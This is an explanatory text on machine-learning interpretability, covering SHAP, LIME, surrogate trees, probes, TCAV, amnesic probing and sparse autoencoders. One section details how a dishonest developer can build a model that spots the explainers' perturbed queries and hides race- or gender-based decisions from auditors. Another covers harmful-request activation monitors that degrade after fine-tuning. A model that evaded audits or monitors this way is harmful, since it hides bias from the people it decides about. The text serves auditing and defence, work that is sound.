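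| Order | Income adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 20 | 30 |
| History, then income | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the rise of 50. For a set $N$ of $d$ inputs, with $v(S)$ the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

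The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

The two values do not show the interaction between income and history. Alone, income adds 20 points and history adds 10, so the other 20 of the 50 points appear only when the model has both. The Shapley rule splits those 20 points equally. Used as a surrogate, the values give the formula 10 + 30 (if income is present) + 20 (if history is present). This formula matches the model when both inputs are present or both are absent, but it predicts 40 for income alone and 30 for history alone, each 10 too high.

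Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty, fits the empty and full sets exactly, and weights every other set by

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

In the credit example, the two partial cases get equal weight, and dividing the 50 points into 30 and 20 gives the smallest squared error on them.

Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only linear explanation with three properties. The values add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of inputs, its value does not fall. This is an advantage over LIME, whose weights are a matter of judgement. But most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone must decide what the output is when an input is "absent" before the theorem applies.

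SHAP values are also slow to compute exactly. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so SHAP software usually evaluates only a sample of them. For ensembles of decision trees, however, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in reasonable time.

### What "absent" means

The usual solution is to replace an absent input with a value from a baseline, such as the average applicant. The loan network from the start has a score of 2 × missed payments − savings. Its applicant, with three missed payments, one child and two months of savings, scores 4. For a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the input's distance from the baseline:

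| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Missed payments | Children | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 missed payments, 2 months saved | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 missed payments, 4 months saved | −4 | +6 | 0 | +2 |
| 0 missed payments, 0 months saved | 0 | +6 | 0 | −2 |

The same savings leave the risk score unchanged, raise it or lower it, depending on the baseline they are compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) seem right to argue, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that this is a fault only when researchers omit the baseline or present one result as the only possible one. A rejected applicant would probably learn most from a comparison with accepted applicants.

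When inputs are correlated, the user must also choose where the replacement values come from. Suppose everyone in the lender's records has as many children as missed payments, and an applicant has three of each and average savings. The marginal version of SHAP draws replacements from all applicants and gives missed payments 2 points and children 0. The conditional version draws them only from applicants who match on the inputs already present. Knowing the number of children then reveals the number of missed payments, so each gets 1 point, even though the network's score does not depend on children.

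Conditional SHAP values show which information predicts the model's score, while marginal SHAP values show which inputs change it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but their practical algorithms usually assume that inputs are independent, which produces marginal values. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values as the default for tree models on tabular data. If a SHAP chart is labeled with neither the baseline nor the version used, its numbers are undefined.

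### One tree for the whole model

To build a global surrogate, the developer runs the black box on many inputs and trains a small decision tree to predict its outputs. *ReasonX* (2026) does this in five lines of code, fitting a tree of depth three to a neural network's predicted labels instead of the true ones.

Each split in a decision tree divides the remaining cases, so the data soon run out. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate more data by estimating the distribution of the training inputs, drawing new inputs that would reach the branch they are about to split, and querying the black box for the labels. On all 12 combinations of task and model in their main comparison, the resulting trees matched the black box better than trees from CART, a standard algorithm.

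For a random forest that predicted prostate cancer outcomes, their tree scored 0.900 for fidelity on held-out patients, compared with 0.818 for CART's tree. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. The forest scored only 0.749 against the true outcomes, so the tree closely matched the predictions of a mediocre model.

The user chooses the size of the tree, and a larger tree usually matches the black box better but takes longer to read. A useful report therefore gives held-out fidelity for several sizes. It should also give the fidelity of a constant answer, because if a lender's model accepts 90 percent of applicants, predicting acceptance for everyone matches the model 90 percent of the time. Fidelity also varies between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps of up to 13.5 percent for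 global surrogates, and gaps remained even when the black boxes were trained on equal numbers of cases from each group.

Individual splits also call for caution, because some depend on the random draw of samples. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. With 20,000 samples per split, 67 percent of corresponding nodes were identical on average, compared with 25 percent for an older sampling method.

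For some black boxes the approximation error can be zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. That tree may still be far too large to read, so one may still have to choose between fidelity and size.

### When methods disagree

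For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 84 percent had often found that two methods disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers also compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the output changes with each input and require access to the model's internals. On a neural network with seven inputs about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank.

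How closely explanation methods agree also depends on the unit they score. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when both scored the same patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

A more recent paper, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), compares LIME and SHAP on credit data. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but the input LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result depends on how the numbers are rescaled and is not a consensus.

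Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the loan network, one more month of savings lowers the score by 1, so a local linear fit gives savings a coefficient of −1. That coefficient describes what would happen if savings changed. SHAP instead describes how an applicant differs from the average, so it gives savings 0 for an applicant with average savings. The same distinction probably explains why Krishna and colleagues found two groups among the gradient methods. One group reports slopes, and the other multiplies a slope by the input's value or its distance from a baseline. Methods within each group agreed, but the two groups disagreed with each other.

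Sarpong and Commey propose some checks before reporting that two explanation methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, with the same baseline and treatment of absent inputs, and the user should measure the sampling error by running each method with more samples. Few practitioners seem to have such a procedure. When Krishna and colleagues asked users how they resolve disagreements, in 86 percent of responses the users described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

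Developers can also train the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

### Unrealistic inputs, and how to exploit them

LIME and SHAP both make the mistake of querying the model on inputs that could hardly exist. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) describes a model with two inputs, the size and price of a house. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP keeps the size and replaces the price with prices from other houses, which creates mansions at the price of a cottage. The training data contained no such houses, so training did not constrain the model's outputs for them, yet the explanation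 depends on those outputs.

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built a model out of three parts:

- a biased model that decides by race alone, or by gender in the case of loans
- a harmless model that uses an unrelated input, such as a randomly generated one
- a detector that they trained to distinguish real records from perturbed ones

The attack sends records that look real to the biased model and records that look perturbed to the harmless one. Real people therefore receive biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model. In one case from the COMPAS data on defendants, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the random input from 0 to 0.42.

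The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack removed race or gender from first place, and how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the biased decision.

| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Biased decisions kept (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME kept every biased decision, but those built to fool SHAP lost between 9 and 25 percent of the decisions the developer wanted. Changing LIME's neighbourhood width did not stop the attack. However, models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so auditors gain some protection by keeping their choice of method secret.

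An auditor could also catch these models without any explanation method. They decide real cases by race alone, so comparing decisions across races would reveal the bias. The attack matters more when the bias is subtler and the comparison shows only a moderate difference, which correlated inputs might also produce. An auditor would then turn to LIME or SHAP.

Most fixes try to make the perturbed inputs realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced LIME's and SHAP's sampling with generators that learn how the inputs vary together, and they gave the attacker the same generators. With the better generators, the attack on LIME succeeded much less often on the COMPAS and German credit data, but not on the communities data. That dataset has 100 input variables, many of them shares that must add up to one, and the generators probably missed such constraints while the attacker's detector learned them.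 The new sampling also changed LIME's explanations of non-adversarial models considerably, but barely changed SHAP's.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) keeps the perturbed inputs but compares the black box's decision on each one with its decisions on the most similar real cases. If decisions on perturbed inputs are abnormal much more often than decisions on real ones, the auditor has reason to suspect deception. Checking individual inputs in the same way helps recover the hidden explanation, and it exposed the masked inputs in the paper's tests on real data. A model that wasn't built to deceive can also behave oddly on unrealistic inputs, so abnormal decisions justify an investigation but don't prove fraud.

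Both repairs require realistic data that the auditor can trust, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to the training data. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists further repairs, including conditional Shapley values, which avoid impossible combinations of inputs. But as the example with children and missed payments showed, an input that the model ignores can still receive a nonzero conditional Shapley value. An auditor looking for the use of race would have to work out whether race received its score because the model uses it or only because it correlates with other inputs.

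### What outputs reveal about the inside

The engineer's rewritten loan network has the activation (3, 1, 2) where the original has (4, 2, 2), but the two networks' scores match for every applicant. LIME, SHAP and a decision tree therefore produce the same explanation for both networks if the settings and random draws are the same. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the axioms for attribution methods. The property is reasonable to want when explaining behaviour, but it means a surrogate fitted to outputs cannot show how a network represents anything.

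Two models are guaranteed to get the same SHAP values only if their outputs match everywhere, including on the perturbed inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that agreed on their predictions but were not identical functions, and in 76.8 percent of pairs, the three inputs SHAP ranked highest differed by at least one. Different SHAP values for two models thus show that the functions differ somewhere, but not that the networks represent their inputs differently.

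High fidelity to a model's outputs is not enough to justify replacing the model with a surrogate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model, the surrogate, to the network's outputs and another to the true costs. The surrogate explained 92 percent of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67 percent of the variance in the true costs. The network explained 87 percent of the variance in the true costs, and the linear model fitted to them explained 78 percent. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part contained much of what made the network accurate.

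A developer who wants a simpler model should therefore train one on the true outcomes as well as one on the black box's outputs, and test both for accuracy as described earlier. The surrogate might still be more accurate on other data, since the black box can label as many new inputs as the developer generates. As Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", so if either model passes the test, the developer can deploy it and stop approximating the black box.

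## Testing whether a representation contains a concept you can name

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction in terms of the model's inputs. Many concepts that people care about, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a word is a noun, are not inputs. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for such a concept in them. They collect examples with and without the concept, then test whether a simple classifier can distinguish the two groups using only the activations.

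### Training a linear probe

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the model stays as it was. In the loan network, whose first two neurons hold missed payments plus and minus children, a probe with weights (½, −½, 0) and $b = -1.5$ answers "yes" for applicants with two or more children.

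Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, follows a typical recipe for language models. To build a detector of harmful requests:

1. Collect up to 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and delete exact duplicates.
2. Set aside 30 percent for testing, and keep prompts built from the same template on the same side of the split.
3. Run each prompt through the model and record the activation at its last position in one layer.
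4. Fit the probe on the training prompts and score it on the rest.

In two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes had a median AUROC on held-out prompts of 0.95 for harmful requests and 0.85 for prompts containing personal information. But the held-out prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so a probe could score well by detecting a quirk of the dataset. A probe for high-stakes situations reached 0.98 on prompts generated from templates, but Duan treats that figure as a diagnostic, not an estimate of performance in the field.

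### Concept activation vectors

A probe's direction can also serve to test whether a concept affects an output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and record their activations at one layer.
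2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ has length one, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
3. For each zebra picture $x$, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activation moves along $v$.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 3 is the directional derivative

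$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(f(x) + \epsilon v) - g(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation and $g$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score.

The loan network adds neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts neuron 3, so its gradient is (1, 1, −1) for every applicant. The derivative along the direction for missed payments, (1, 1, 0)/√2, is √2, and the TCAV score is 1. The derivative is 0 along the direction for children and −1 along the direction for savings. Children and savings both get a TCAV score of 0, although savings lower every applicant's risk and children have no effect. The score also does not reflect the size of the derivatives, so derivatives of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −2 give a score of 0.75 even though their average is negative. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes size into account.

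Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 in a t-test. This removed some layers in which dots had seemed important for zebras. But with 500 runs the test can detect a very small difference, so a concept that passes may still be unimportant.

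TCAV did well in an experiment where the correct answer was known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of which were wrong, then tested them without captions to measure how much each had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of these networks, they identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

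The researchers in that experiment knew which two concepts to test, but in practice people have to guess, and expert knowledge helps. For a model that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. This fits the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

### Choosing the layer, the contrast examples and the probe

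Classifiers can detect some concepts more accurately at some layers than at others. In the image networks that Kim and colleagues studied, classifiers detected colours accurately at every layer, but detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. Researchers therefore usually probe several layers. If they report only the best one, they should choose it using different examples from those they use for the final score.

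The contrast examples determine what the direction means. A probe trained to separate brown hair from random photographs may mostly detect hair, or people. Training it to separate brown hair from black hair isolates the colour. Kim and colleagues recommend such contrasts for related concepts.

A poor contrast can reverse the conclusion. Suppose again that everyone in the lender's examples has as many children as missed payments. Neuron 2 is then always zero, so a classifier that looks for parents can use only neuron 1. The classifier's vector is (1, 0, 0), which represents missed payments as much as children. The derivative along this vector is 1, so the TCAV score for children is 1, although the network ignores children.

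A probe with hidden layers can find information that a linear probe misses, but a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activation preserves everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model organises information.

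### A perfect probe for a concept the model ignores

Even a small, accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the concept it detects. Suppose a spam filter has two hidden units. Unit 1 is 1 if the email is in French, unit 2 is 1 if it contains a suspicious link, and the output copies unit 2.

| Email | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Spam? | Spam? (unit 1 set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, link | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
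| French, no link | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| English, link | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| English, no link | 0 | 0 | no | no |

A probe for French classifies every new email correctly. Yet ablating unit 1 changes none of the filter's decisions, so the filter does not use this information even though it is present.

This also happens in trained language models. Dingeto (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, 2026) trained models so that linear probes could read chosen content from an activation, and found that altering the activation there barely changed the models' behaviour. Madsen and colleagues cite this gap between the information a probe can read and the information a model uses as one reason to build concepts into a model during training.

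Even when a probe scores well, it may have learned to compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the representation, or the model may not use the information the probe found. Control tasks and description length address only the first problem. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the activation.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang test whether a probe can succeed by memorising. Their probes assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so every occurrence of "dog" might count as an adverb. Only a probe that memorises words can learn these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

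| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The thousand-unit probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task and was far better at memorising. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer worked better. However, the simplest probes seem unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. At finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe, the simplest tested, scored 89.0 percent, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent.

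A small lead in probe accuracy is poor evidence that one layer represents grammar better than another. The linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe because many words are usually the same part of speech wherever they appear.

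Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property. This slightly overstates the evidence, since random labels do not rule out that the representation may instead encode a correlated property, such as missed payments rather than children.

Others object to the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, so the best probe for the control task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

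A control is most useful when researchers design it around a specific shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so position alone does not explain their performance. The average difference in AUROC was 0.28 in a LLaMA model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

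### Counting the bits

Accuracy records how well a probe ends up doing, but not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version:

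1. Alice sends the first block of labels without compression.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left.

For $n$ labels with $K$ possible values, in blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

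$$t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j=t_{m-1}+1}^{t_m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_{m-1}$ labels gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it reads the activation $h_j$.

For example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels can be split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. If the concept is easy to read, the probe might give the correct labels a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of 190 bits. If the probe has to memorise, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 514 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, but the shorter code shows that the first probe needed far fewer examples.

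The other version, variational coding, directly counts the code length needed for the probe's weights as well as for its errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the result as an upper bound on the description length.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the tagging task that Hewitt and Liang used. On ELMo's word embedding layer, which doesn't use context, a large probe scored 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on random ones. The variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

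Accuracy correctly reflects how predictable the labels are here, although Voita and Titov conclude that it is wrong. A random tag that depends only on the word is easier to predict from the word alone than a real tag that also depends on context. Researchers usually want to know how simply the activations are organised with respect to the labels, and description length is a better measure of that.

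The variational and online codes do not always agree. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the embeddings, and the trained model nearly always had the shorter code. One exception was the second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained model and 54.3 for the random one, while the online code was 55 kilobits for the trained model and 65 for the random one. Small differences in code length should be interpreted as cautiously as small differences in accuracy.

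Neither code can show that the model uses the concept. In the spam filter, a probe needs very few bits to describe which emails are in French.

### Removing the concept

To test for use, researchers can delete the concept from the activation and let the rest of the model run. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the operation

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

removes everything that $h$ contains along $v$. Removing the direction for children, (1, −1, 0)/√2, from the loan activation (4, 2, 2) leaves (3, 3, 2). A probe for children now finds zero, and the risk score is still 4.

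Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed concepts from the representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Because one probe rarely finds every direction that carries a concept, they trained a probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until the probes did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

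A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing the most common label. Yet removing that information from the last layer left word-prediction accuracy at 94 percent. Removing detailed parts of speech cut accuracy from 94 to 12 percent, while removing random directions cut it to 56 percent. In a separate test of BERT's ability to predict hidden words, removing basic parts of speech lowered accuracy from 82 to 17 percent for determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent for nouns.

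Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. The phrase result is better evidence for the same point, because this correlation covers only six properties. Their raw accuracies are also hard to compare, since the most common label's share of cases ranged from 11 to 86 percent.

Their method removed up to 738 directions from activations of 768 numbers, which leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three properties and added two methods that are more precise. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other examples to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the concept. The table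 gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1 percent.

| Property removed | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
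| Basic part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated probes, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so this version of the test gives no evidence that BERT uses those two. With the newer methods, random removal has little effect and targeted removal still does harm, which is evidence that BERT does use them. These results also suggest that most of the original damage came from destroying other information.

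A null result is harder to interpret. These methods delete only linear information, and Elazar and colleagues found that after they removed a property from one layer, later layers could often recover it. The model may also have finished using the information before the layer being tested. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers made its predictions of hidden words somewhat worse. From the last-layer result, we can therefore safely conclude only that BERT did not need a linear record of phrase starts at that layer.

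### When the model changes, the probe can fail

A probe is fitted to one version of one model and can give wrong results on another. The engineer's rewritten loan network stores missed payments, children and savings in separate neurons, with the number of children in neuron 2. The old probe still computes the number of children as half the difference between neurons 1 and 2, so for an applicant with four missed payments and no children, it gives two children instead of zero.

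Further training has a similar effect. Dingeto trained small eight-layer language models on stories built from templates, then continued training them. Within 1,500 steps, probes that had worked on the earlier models fell to near chance. The information was still there, and Dingeto made it readable to the old probes by fitting an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant, to convert the new activations into the old format. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of activations and no concept labels. It restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, including transfers between separately trained models. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

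Duan found a milder version of the same problem in the larger Gemma and Qwen models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 percent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. Probes for personal information degraded most, and those for a model's refusals were fairly stable. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the loss in the cases Duan checked, so here too the information had mostly survived.

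Duan tried realignment without labels on 111 failing cases, and it repaired all of them. The criterion for repair was lenient (an AUROC above 0.70), but the recovery was good. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

AUROC understates how much worse an unrepaired probe performs in use. Across all the updates, the median AUROC of the harmful-request probes fell by 0.024. But with the threshold set so that 1 percent of harmless prompts were flagged, the median share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by 10 percentage points.

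Realignment cannot help when the information has gone, which developers can check by training a new probe. Dingeto took a version of the language model Pythia-160M that had been trained to make chosen words easy to read, then continued training it without trying to keep them readable. Within 250 steps, the AUROC of even freshly trained probes fell from about 0.98 to 0.83. Developers who rely on a probe should therefore retest it after every fine-tuning run, try realignment if it fails, and train a new one if that does not work.

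Duan changed the models but kept the test prompts, so these results do not show how a probe would perform on new kinds of text. If a developer has trained a harmful-request probe on short English prompts and wants to use it on long conversations in other languages, they need labelled examples of those conversations, even if the model has not changed.

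## Finding concepts in a representation without naming them first

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already thought of and collected examples for. An auditor who never suspects that the lender's network encodes family size won't train a probe for it. Researchers have therefore tried splitting activations into features first and then working out what each one represents. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, whose design is based on a hypothesis about why single neurons are hard to interpret.

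### More features than dimensions

The loan network has three neurons and three features, so an engineer could give each feature its own neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why this may not work in larger networks. If each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and it would benefit from representing many more. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using feature directions that are not at right angles to each other.

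Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction, with negative results set to zero, gives a reading of how much of that feature is present. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the readings are 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

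Superposition works only if few features are present at once. This condition is plausible for language, since most sentences are unrelated to most concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. Researchers do this by training a second network. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each entry in a dictionary of learned features, and its decoder uses the coefficients to rebuild the activation:

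$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, the autoencoder's estimate of one feature. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes large coefficients costly.

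The two-neuron layer shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions sum to zero, so the coefficients (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1), or (2 + t, t, t) for any positive t all reconstruct the activation (2, 0) perfectly. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses one feature instead of three.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. For (2, 0), the loss with only feature 1 active is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.4, the estimated strength is 1.8 instead of 2. Several newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka autoencoders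 learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

Researchers must choose the size of the dictionary and the number of features active at once. More active features give a better reconstruction but a longer explanation. A larger dictionary can separate concepts that a smaller one lumps together, but it may also split one concept into many. No setting is known to be right, though description length offers one way to compare them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical setting for the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary had 32 times as many features (73,728), with between 80 and 320 active at once. Training each one on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) took about 12 hours on one processor.

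Sparse features also don't always correspond to meaningful concepts. Suppose nearly all the lender's applicants have as many children as missed payments. One of each adds (1, 1, 0) + (1, −1, 0) = (2, 0, 0) to the activation. If each feature's direction has length one, the two separate features need coefficients that add up to about 2.8, while a single merged feature along (1, 0, 0) needs only 2. The penalty is therefore lower for a merged "missed payments and children" feature, even though the network's output depends only on missed payments.

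### From a one-layer model to Claude

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) first showed that the method could work on small language models. They found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 researchers trained dictionaries on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic also released a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the bridge came up in its answers whatever the question. This was good evidence that the feature's direction affected the output, but little evidence about the millions of other features.

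Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers would require inserting several autoencoders, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

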